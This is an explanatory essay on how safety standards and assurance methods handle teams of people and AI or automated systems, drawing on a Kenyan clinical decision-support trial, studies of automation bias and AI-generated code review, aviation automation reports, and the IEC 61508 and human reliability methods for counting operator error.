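# Safety standards for teams of people and intelligent machines

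## What human-machine teams are and how safety standards work

A safety standard is a published document that sets out what a product, a way of working or an organisation must satisfy to keep the risk to people tolerable. Engineers wrote most such standards for equipment that either works or fails, and for operators who use that equipment as a tool. This fits newer software poorly, because the software assesses a situation, reports what seems to be wrong, recommends a response and sometimes shares the controls, so the outcome depends on how the person and the software act together. Engineers call this pairing a human-machine team. Assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, then has to cover the team as a whole as well as the person and the software individually.

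### A second reader in the clinic

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, runs software of this kind. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Each time the officer moves on from an important field in her notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, a tool named AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. The model returns green for no concern, yellow to show a bell that she may ignore, or red to open a window that she must acknowledge before continuing. Even after a red alert, she doesn't have to change anything. Michigan Public (2026) reported on one clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with stopping her from sending a sick child home; a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

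A randomised trial provides stronger evidence about the tool than one good catch. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2 per cent of the patients whose officer had the tool and in 2.0 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it. This estimate favours the tool, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial does not establish whether the tool has a modest benefit or none.

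A panel of experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers, all registered practitioners, followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was clinically justified in only 284. Someone who had examined only the software, or only the officers' qualifications, could not have predicted how often the officers would not fully follow the advice.

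*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same tool, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without access to it. For officers without access, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown, as a baseline. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing officers the alerts made hardly any difference. Penda's staff then watched people work and found that the tool had become slow because many officers were calling the model at once, and that some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the alerts. Managers coached officers to type their notes during the visit and showed each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with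 their colleagues'. With these changes, the rate fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it. The relative reduction in treatment errors was 4.3 per cent in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7 per cent afterwards.

The results call for caution because OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors who judged the errors read written records and never saw the patients, and two doctors reading the same record agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance. Penda also made its changes close together, so the effect of the faster code can't be separated from that of the coaching. But both changed how officer and tool worked together, and the benefit grew after them.

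Hospital wards show a similar pattern with a much simpler tool, the early warning score, which combines a patient's vital signs to flag who may soon get worse. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, reports that outside intensive care the common scores usually rank patients by risk of death with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The evidence that patients fare better once a hospital adopts such a score is limited and inconsistent. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* reports that nurses can find it hard to justify their worry about a patient before the model reaches its threshold, which may be part of the reason.

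### What counts as a team

AI Consult is an intelligent support system, meaning software that interprets a situation for a person and advises, warns, plans or acts within limits. Whether such software and its user also make a team depends on the definition. The most useful definition for safety work comes from aviation. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues on electric aircraft that take off vertically, defines a human-machine team as one or more people and one or more machine agents working interdependently towards a collective goal. The paper adds that the machine must be able to carry out its role with some operational independence.

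Interdependence can mean that one member's task needs the other's, or that the joint result has consequences for each of them. The Nairobi team is a plain example of the first kind, because the model has no input until the officer types, and the officer cannot get past a red alert without looking at it. The dependence is less visible in the warning system described in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol. The system predicts deterioration from the pattern of nurses' record-keeping, on the theory that nurses chart more when they are watching a patient closely. If nurses came to rely on the system and charted less, it would have less of the data it needs to make predictions.

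The collective goal in the clinic is correct treatment. Operational independence is the condition that AI Consult meets least comfortably. It starts without a request and decides for itself whether to interrupt, but it cannot prescribe anything. Neogi and colleagues also cite a much higher bar, on which a teammate scans its surroundings, decides freely and learns from what happens, and they judged that this exceeded the systems of the time. On the lower bar the clinic has a team, and the lower bar is the right one for safety purposes, because the interdependence is enough to make the outcome a joint product. (Whether a machine deserves the word "teammate" at all is a separate dispute.)

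The terms for human-machine teams are not yet settled. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists ten related concepts. It distinguishes human-machine interaction, where a person operates a machine through an interface; human-machine collaboration and teaming, where the person and machine share a goal; and human-autonomy teaming, where the machine has a distinct role and a high degree of autonomy. These are differences of degree, and a software update can move a product from one category to the next.

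### From hazard to assessment

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, IEC, publish a guide for the committees that draft safety standards. The guide, *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, defines the basic terms. Harm is injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends on how exposed people are, whether the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and which risks are tolerable depends on the values of the society at the time.

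The guide does not specify how to combine probability and severity. The oldest method, which *Definitions and Terminology* traces to a 1711 paper by Abraham de Moivre, is to calculate the expected value of the harm: R = Σ pᵢsᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and sᵢ is its severity. Under this formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand injuries counts the same as one certain injury. A committee that finds this unacceptable can choose another method, such as a table that requires the worst outcomes to be very rare regardless of the expected value.

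A standard turns these terms into a sequence of steps. Suppose an engineer applied them to AI Consult. One hazard is that the officer prescribes a drug the patient must not have while the tool shows green. The engineer estimates the risk by considering how often this would happen, how severe the harm would be, and whether the pharmacist would notice. If the risk is not tolerable, she writes a requirement, such as that the tool shall show red for a listed set of dangerous prescriptions before the patient leaves the room. In many industries the requirement also has a reliability grade, called the safety integrity level. ISO/IEC give an order of priority for the design that follows. The designer should first remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for the user. The engineer estimates the risk again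 after each round and repeats the process until the remaining risk is tolerable.

Two kinds of checking follow, and people often confuse them. Verification tests whether the tool meets its requirement. For example, testers might feed it a thousand records with known errors, then count the red alerts and time them. Validation tests whether the tool serves its purpose, such as whether patients in a working clinic receive fewer dangerous prescriptions. A tool can pass verification and still fail validation. Penda's staff tested their tool extensively before release but missed the slowness, which appeared only under the load of daily practice.

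The last step is assessment, in which someone, preferably not the system's builder, judges whether the evidence is good enough. In many industries the maker collects this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters a good deal for teams, because another clinic with different habits is a different setting.

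ISO/IEC account for people in this chain by requiring drafters to consider misuse that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour will produce, and by counting a person's chance of avoiding the harm as part of the risk. But they rank information for the user, by which they mean manuals and warnings, last among the protective measures because users might not follow it. The same reason applies to an adviser, whose entire output is information that a person might not follow.

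Another difficulty is deciding where the system ends. Electropedia, the IEC's vocabulary, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside from the functional and physical units considered". If the unit considered is the software, the officer is outside it, along with the patient. If the unit is the consultation, she is a component, and someone has to write down what she can be relied on to do. Both definitions allow the second reading, and Guide 51 covers processes and services as well as products, so the habit of drawing the line around the equipment comes from practice.

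### Which documents bind anyone

Newspapers and sales brochures tend to call every one of these documents a standard, although their force differs a great deal.

| Document | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation | Duties, usually with penalties | Everyone within its scope |
| Regulatory guidance | How the regulator reads the law and which methods it will accept | Nobody directly, though ignoring it is risky |
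| Standard | Requirements that a committee agreed by consensus | Nobody, until a law, a regulator or a contract calls for it |
| Technical specification | Requirements on a matter still in development | As for a standard |
| Technical report | Information without requirements | Nobody |

ISO says that a technical report is meant to inform, so a company's claim of "compliance" with one is meaningless. ISO also publishes documents that are faster to produce and more provisional. A publicly available specification is published to meet an urgent market need and lapses after six years at most unless ISO turns it into a full standard. A workshop agreement needs only the consensus of its participants, whereas Guide 51 needed approval from at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that voted.

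The word "mandatory" can be misleading. ISO's glossary describes European standards, which are marked EN, as mandatory for members of CEN, the European standards committee. Those members are national standards bodies, which have to adopt the text, so the requirement doesn't apply to factories.

A new type of airliner needs a certificate from an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. Federal regulation requires the designer to limit how often equipment enters states that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and to alert the crew when it does, but it doesn't specify how. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes two standards that describe a method: ARP4754B on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety. According to Neogi and colleagues, the authorities recognise these standards as a means of compliance. A manufacturer may propose another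 method but must persuade the authority that it is as good, so in practice the voluntary standards are close to compulsory. Similarly, under European product law, a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, gains a legal presumption that the product meets the matching requirements.

Standards also differ in what they apply to. A product standard sets properties that the product must have, such as a maximum surface temperature. Process standards like ARP4754B set the steps that developers must take and the records they must keep, on the theory that disciplined work leaves fewer mistakes. A management-system standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality or ISO/IEC 42001 for artificial intelligence, covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, internal audits and corrective actions, so certification to one is not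 evidence that any particular product is safe.

At Penda in Nairobi, a product standard would cover the alert's wording, speed and error rate. A management-system standard would cover whether Penda had a routine such as its tracking of unresolved alerts. Checking the alert and the routine would not show how many good alerts changed a treatment, so a company could be certified under both standards without knowing that number.

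### Certified parts and working teams

The traditional method certifies parts and then reasons about how they fit together. It has a good record where engineers can specify the fit. For example, a relief valve opens at a stated pressure, the vessel withstands a higher one, and anyone can compare the two figures. Those who think the method is no longer sufficient point to its assumptions. Neogi and colleagues observe that the American airworthiness rules implicitly treat the aircraft as the tool of a pilot who is responsible for its safe operation. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project page from a robotics research consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that current assurance methods, such as the Pentagon's system safety standard MIL-STD-882E, are inadequate for human-machine teams. It says that no method yet links the safety properties people want from the whole system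 to software requirements that engineers can verify. The page is making the case for a research project, so its claims deserve some caution, but the gap it describes is real, as a small calculation with the Kenyan figures shows.

Let q be the share of alerts that are right, a the chance that the clinician acts on a right alert, and b the chance that she acts on a wrong one. Out of 100 alerts, 100qa end in a correction and 100(1 − q)b in an error that the tool introduced. A laboratory can measure q from the software alone, and it was about 0.92 in the trial if "mostly safe and appropriate" counts as right. Neither the software alone nor the clinician's qualifications can establish a or b. Officers fully followed at most 195 of the 918 good alerts, assuming every alert they fully followed was good, so a was at most about 21 per cent. If partial compliance also counts, the upper limit is 84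 per cent.

These numbers also change. Penda's coaching was meant to raise a, and it may well have raised b too, since an officer whose manager is counting her unresolved alerts has a reason to give in even to the wrong ones. The general tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of output, over contrary evidence is called automation bias. Whether a method that certifies parts can give confidence in a team depends on whether anyone can establish a and b before the system enters service and notice when they change.

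## How a team can fail when each part works

A clinician can become more likely to act on a wrong alert even when the software hasn't changed since it was tested and she is as qualified as before. The same is true of pilots, drivers and programmers who work with machines. Researchers have described several ways such a team can fail even though the person and the machine would each pass inspection. Most of these raise one of two numbers in a short formula.

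### The error rate of a pair

Suppose that a machine gives an answer in every case and a person has the final word. The machine is wrong with probability m. When it is wrong, the person accepts its answer with probability b, as in the Kenyan calculation. When it is right, she may still get the case wrong, because she overrules it or slips while carrying it out, and this happens with probability h. The machine is either right or wrong in each case, so the team's error rate T is

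T = m × b + (1 − m) × h

The formula assumes that a person who rejects a wrong answer from the machine then finds the right one. If she often fails to do so, b has to include every case in which the machine is wrong and she ends up wrong too, whether or not she accepted its answer.

An engineer who tests the parts separately may know the machine's error rate, m, and the person's error rate when working alone. If the machine errs in 5 per cent of cases and the unaided person in 20 per cent, the product of the two rates is 1 per cent. That product is the team's error rate only if the person works out each case as though she hadn't seen the machine's answer, and if the cases that defeat the machine are no harder for her than the rest. The second condition fails if, for example, the machine errs mostly on blurred scans, which are likely to be hard for her too.

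A more accurate machine can even make the team worse. The figures below are invented to show how.

| | Older machine | Newer machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is wrong (m) | 10% | 5% |
| Person accepts a wrong answer (b) | 20% | 80% |
| Person errs when the machine is right (h) | 2% | 2% |
| Team is wrong (T) | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The newer machine makes half as many errors, but its user sees so few of them that she stops checking most of its answers, and the team's error rate rises by more than half. The formula can be rewritten as T = h + m(b − h), so when m is halved, the team gets worse if b − h more than doubles, which here happens when b passes 38 per cent. Even if the newer machine's user never spoiled a right answer, her team would be wrong in 4 per cent of cases. The algebra can't prove that people accept more errors from a better machine, though they have less reason to check one that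 is usually right.

The person improves on the machine alone only if she removes more errors than she adds, which in the formula means that m(1 − b) must be greater than (1 − m)h. If the machine errs in one case in a hundred and she spoils 2 per cent of its right answers, she adds about two errors per hundred cases and has only one to catch. But this comparison treats all errors as equally serious. A safety engineer will still want to keep her if the error she catches would have killed someone and the two she adds would waste an afternoon.

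### Automation bias

Automation bias, which raises b, develops because checking takes effort and, with a good machine, nearly always turns up nothing. Each uneventful week gives her less reason to check in the next. The bias shows when she accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones, and with no less confidence.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, produced this pattern in the laboratory. They gave 359 people seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and let the other 238 consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the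 time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong.

People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, and it was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

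People were wrong on 68.5 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong and on 29.0 per cent when it was right, so the formula gives T = 0.29 + 0.395m. If people kept behaving this way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, they would do better with it than alone as long as it was wrong less than about 64 per cent of the time. But the chatbot would do better without them whenever it was wrong less than about 48 per cent of the time. The pair would therefore beat both of its members only if the chatbot was wrong between about 48 and 64 per cent of the time, which is too often for it to be worth buying.

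The experiment's puzzles were designed to make a wrong answer attractive, its participants had no relevant expertise, and its adviser was wrong half the time, a rate no firm would knowingly accept in a system it deployed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can accept an adviser's errors at a high rate than evidence of how often a nurse or a pilot would accept them.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a Wharton Executive Education article from the researchers' own business school, reports that this made people far more likely to override wrong advice. But according to the paper, faulty advice consistently lowered accuracy across all three experiments, which had 1,372 participants in total, and neither payment with feedback nor time pressure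 eliminated the pattern. Such feedback is also hard to provide at work, where a doctor may never learn that the advice she took was wrong.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. A tester who recruits only sceptical engineers will therefore measure a value of b that is too low for the eventual users.

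Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from automation bias because the person stops reasoning altogether instead of making a particular kind of error. Both raise b, so they have the same consequence for a safety assessment.

### Unwarranted distrust

The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial had the opposite problem. They completely ignored at least 150 alerts that the experts rated as good. Such errors belong to h.

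People often have good reason to start distrusting a tool. If it interrupts too often, or its alerts come too late to be useful, users learn to dismiss them without reading. Shaw and Nave also point to earlier research in which seeing an algorithm make a mistake affected people's willingness to take its advice. The habit of dismissing alerts then persists, because people who don't read them never find out which were right.

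Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A count of overrides can't measure this. An override rate of 20 per cent could come from a user who catches every error of a machine that is wrong a fifth of the time, or from one who dismisses a fifth of alerts at random. To tell them apart, someone has to determine afterwards which alerts were right, which in Kenya took a panel of experts. Like Penda's coaching, pressing staff to follow more alerts risks lowering h and raising b together.

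### Losing track of the situation

A person who watches a machine can lose situation awareness, which is her knowledge of what is happening, what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues described this problem early, in a 1951 report on air traffic control. Neogi and colleagues point out that Fitts's group claimed only that people are poor *passive* monitors. Designers often cite the report for the broader claim that people are bad at monitoring. The distinction matters because designers can change how passive a monitor is.

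Fitts also listed what people do best and what machines do best, and engineers have divided work along such lines ever since. If a designer gives the machine everything it does well, the person may have little to do except watch, which Fitts thought people would do badly. Neogi and colleagues warn that this sets the person up to fail. Nothing happens when she skips a check on an ordinary day, so her habit of checking weakens without anyone noticing.

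The risk grows under an authority-responsibility mismatch, where the machine has the authority to act but the person is responsible for the result. Neogi and colleagues give the example of electric aircraft that take off vertically. These aircraft can be hard to control while switching from flying on their wings to hovering on their rotors, so engineers have proposed an automatic hover mode. In one version, the mode engages by itself below a certain ground speed. The pilot remains responsible for the landing but may have to check the displays frequently to know which mode the aircraft is in.

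Airline pilots already have this difficulty. FAA's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, published in 2013 by a working group of authorities, manufacturers and researchers, found continuing errors in which crews were confused about which mode the automatic flight system was in. Such confusion shows when a pilot takes an action that would have been correct in a different mode. A later recommendation, FAA's *ACT ARC Rec 19 3*, raises a similar concern about systems that calculate and present information without operating the controls. Their complexity makes it harder for pilots to notice that the information is late, incomplete or degraded.

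In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The software had trouble classifying what it had detected, and the operator, whose job was to step in, was looking at a screen.

### Skills that fade

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the problem of lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator most needs practised skill at that moment, but the automation has taken away her practice. A very reliable system may therefore call for more training than an unreliable one, because its operator has so few chances to learn from ordinary work.

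The loss of skill is best documented in cockpits. The 2013 working group found weaknesses in pilots' manual flying, including how they recognise and recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. It recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise manual flying and check how well they do it. In medicine, according to Shaw and Nave, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues showed that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy, an examination of the inside of the body with a camera, can become worse at diagnosis without it. A drop in performance may also come from a harder mix of patients or a busier clinic. To isolate the loss of skill, researchers would have to follow similar doctors who never used AI.

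A person can lose skill with almost no visible sign while the machine is working. The team's results may even improve as the person's own ability declines. The only direct way to detect the loss is to measure the person's performance without the machine, in a simulator or on selected days. Airlines do something similar when they encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then.

A person who has lost the skill to do a task also becomes worse at judging the machine's attempts at it, so b rises as well. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a report that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior ones. Such a rule depends on a supply of people who learned to judge code by writing it, and it doesn't itself produce more of them.

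### Handing over too late

Many designs rely on a person to take control when the machine reaches its limits. This works only if the person can notice the problem, understand it and act before harm occurs. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 30 metres a second. If the driver takes two seconds to look up, three to make sense of the road and one to reach the brake, the car covers 180 metres before it starts to slow down.

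The other failures lengthen these intervals. Someone who has lost track of the situation needs longer to understand it, and someone out of practice needs longer to act. Someone who trusts the machine can also start late, because they wait for it to cope. As an example of the danger of waiting, The Straits Times column describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object on the road. The account is second-hand and omits the number of drivers, so the percentage deserves little weight.

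When investigators review a late handover, they often find that the person took the right action too late to help. Readers of the report may conclude that she was slow, although the designer had left her too little time. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

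Neogi and colleagues say that an analyst who proposes to rely on an aircraft's pilot to protect against a fault has to consider whether the pilot will have the time, awareness and skill to respond. For some faults, there may be nothing useful the pilot can do. For example, if the system that controls the individual rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, it is unclear what any pilot could do to recover the aircraft.

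### More output than people can check

Like a handover, review can fail because people have too little time, though they are short of hours rather than seconds. When a machine produces work faster than people can read it, they must let work wait, look at each piece less carefully or leave some of it unchecked. Software companies have the best records of this, because programmers submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague normally reviews before it enters the product.

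*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. Output per developer roughly doubled. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

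The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, and the share approved without comment stayed near half. Because the volume of changes also grew, about 99 went in without human review for every 11 that had before. People commented on more changes in total than before, but the number of changes grew faster.

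A change that nobody reads has a b of 1 unless an automated reviewer checks it, in which case b depends on whether the two machines tend to miss the same errors. He and colleagues found no sign of the expected drop in quality, though their measures were rough. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. Much of the lost review may have been catching little, or the measures may miss what it used to catch. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measures leave out defects nobody has noticed yet, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited access to the tools, so results elsewhere may differ.

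Studies of public code give mixed evidence on whether people review AI-assisted changes less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with them. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review, and that those from developers with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

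Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code takes more rounds of review. He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, although AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code. Both results may be correct, since He and colleagues studied a single company with its own review rules.

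Some developers now use AI to cope with the volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25 per cent to decide which changes deserved attention. The survey provides no evidence that this solves the volume problem. Its data are correlational, and interviews suggest that overloaded teams are the ones that turn to AI review.

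The early signs of overload, more silent approvals and a longer queue for careful review, are easy to count. The company that He and colleagues studied officially measured success by the number of merged changes, which reflected neither.

### Pairs that work and people who rescue systems

Despite these failures, experiments don't support keeping people and machines apart as a general rule. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies and found that, on average, the combination did worse than whichever member was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came where the machine was better than the people, but where people were better, the combination beat both.

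The formula explains why this can happen. A person who is better at the task than the machine knows enough to catch its errors without overruling many of its right answers, but a person who is worse at it will often overrule the machine when it is right.

The same researchers have since built an automated successor, in which AI agents search for studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People and AI together did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35. The comparison with people alone rests on 1,955 results, but only 171 of these also measured the machine by itself. Most of the experiments therefore can't show whether the combination did better than the machine alone.

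Combinations also did better in both comparisons when the person and the machine divided the work between them. This is promising for designers, because a person with her own part to do is not just passively monitoring the machine. But the finding is a correlation across very different experiments, and the researchers treat it as a hypothesis to test. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, and their estimates do not cover slow effects such as loss of skill.

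Laboratory tasks also leave out unplanned situations, where people contribute most to safety. Neogi and colleagues cite the 2013 working group's figures on major incidents in which pilots stepped in and prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of these incidents, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. So in roughly a quarter of all these incidents, the crew had to handle a malfunction without written instructions for it.

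These figures include only the incidents that ended well, so an engineer can't use them to work out how often pilots succeed when they try. They do show that some safety comes from people doing work that no designer specified. The working group's report, from the FAA, adds that pilots often reduce risk this way and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

It is hard to estimate how much safety is lost when the person is removed or reduced to a monitor. Analysts have decades of records on incidents and accidents, which make up most safety data, but the working group found very few sources that record the occasions when a pilot or controller prevented one.

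## How safety standards count the human operator

Chemical plants often rely on both an operator and an automatic shutdown to prevent the same accident. To judge whether the two together are enough, engineers have to estimate the probability that the operator will fail, as they do for the automatic shutdown. They do this within the framework of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working when needed. The published edition dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of the third edition, the first to deal with AI.

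### From a risk target to a grade

An invented plant, with illustrative figures, shows how the method works. Its reactor vessel needs constant cooling. If the cooling fails, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. An alarm prompts the operator to open a vent. If she doesn't, an automatic trip cuts off the feed.

The engineers first define what they are protecting, which IEC calls the equipment under control, and search for the ways it could cause harm. They estimate that the cooling fails once in ten years, so there are 0.1 demands a year on the protections. The company, rather than IEC, sets the target, which is no more than one burst in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ a year. Without protection there would be 0.1 bursts a year, so the protections together have to cut the rate by a factor of 1,000.

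Next the engineers allocate that reduction to safety functions, the actions that bring the vessel to a safe state or keep it there. They expect the operator to fail 1 time in 10 and the trip to fail 1 time in 100:

accidents per year = demands per year × P(operator fails) × P(trip fails) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

The target is just met. Engineers call the operator and the trip "layers of protection", and may multiply their failure probabilities only if the layers fail independently. The 2010 edition therefore requires that measures treated as independent share no part whose failure could make them all fail dangerously.

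A safety function that an electronic system carries out also gets a safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that acts at most once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the level depends on its hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
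|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip, at exactly 1 in 100, is at the better end of SIL 1. The draft allows no claim below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, because IEC considers these the lowest figures a relatively complex system can currently achieve.

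The standards don't assign the operator a safety integrity level. Many analysts in the process industry assume, mostly by convention, that a trained person's response to a clear alarm will fail 1 time in 10. In this plant, that assumption accounts for a tenfold reduction in risk, and the trip, which is extensively documented, accounts for a further hundredfold reduction.

### Random and systematic failures

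The trip's 1 in 100 chance of failure is calculated partly from how often its parts fail through wear. Suppose its valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and nobody can tell until someone tests it. With a test every year, a stuck valve goes undetected for half a year on average, so the valve is out of action for about 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 per cent of the time. Testing twice a year would halve that. The IEC calls such breakdowns random hardware failures, and engineers can estimate their rate from records of similar valves.

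Software doesn't wear out. If a programmer enters the trip pressure in the wrong units, the trip fails every time the pressure rises, until someone corrects the code. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469, repeats the 2010 definition of a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. According to the report, the focus of functional safety moved from random to systematic failures once programmers began to implement safety functions in software.

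IEC concedes in the draft that nobody can in general quantify the probability of a systematic failure. The standard prescribes methods of specifying, designing, reviewing and testing, which become stricter at higher levels. A maker who meets all the requirements may then claim the target failure probability for the function. So when a certificate rates a programmable trip at SIL 2, its claim about the software is a judgement that disciplined work leaves few enough mistakes. The third edition makes this clearer by separating the SIL that a function needs from the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved.

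An operator's failures can be random or systematic. She may occasionally reach for the wrong switch, and a rate describes that fairly well. But if two switches look alike, or if the display shows an old pressure reading, everyone on the shift will tend to make the same mistake, and retraining any one of them won't remove it. Errors in software advice are also systematic. An adviser that errs on 5 per cent of demands errs on particular combinations of readings, and it will probably err again when they recur.

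### Where an operator's error rate comes from

Human reliability analysis replaces the conventional figure of 1 in 10 with an estimate. IEC 62508, *Guidance on human aspects of dependability* (2025), defines human error probability as the probability that an operator will fail in an assigned task. Analysts can estimate it by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities for error. Emergencies usually provide too few of either, so analysts use published methods instead. IEC 62508 names more than a dozen of these.

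SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is among the simplest. It starts from a rate of 1 error in 100 for diagnosing the problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out the response. The analyst then adjusts these rates for performance shaping factors, which are features of the task, workplace or organisation that make errors more or less likely. High stress doubles the rate, and a highly complex problem multiplies it by five. For the operator at the vessel, the error rate for diagnosis is therefore 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1. The rate for opening the vent is so much smaller that it hardly changes the total.

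The result is less exact than it looks. The starting rates and multipliers rely heavily on older tables and expert judgement, and engineers developed the method for nuclear control rooms. IEC 62508 notes that a human error probability is properly a distribution, because people and situations vary. If the operator's true failure rate could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent, the plant's accident rate could range from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. A plant that exactly meets its target on paper may therefore miss it by a factor of three in operation.

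The definition also covers only assigned tasks, so an operator who notices an odd smell and shuts the plant down before any alarm sounds gets no credit in the calculation. The same is true of the pilots who handled malfunctions that no checklist covered.

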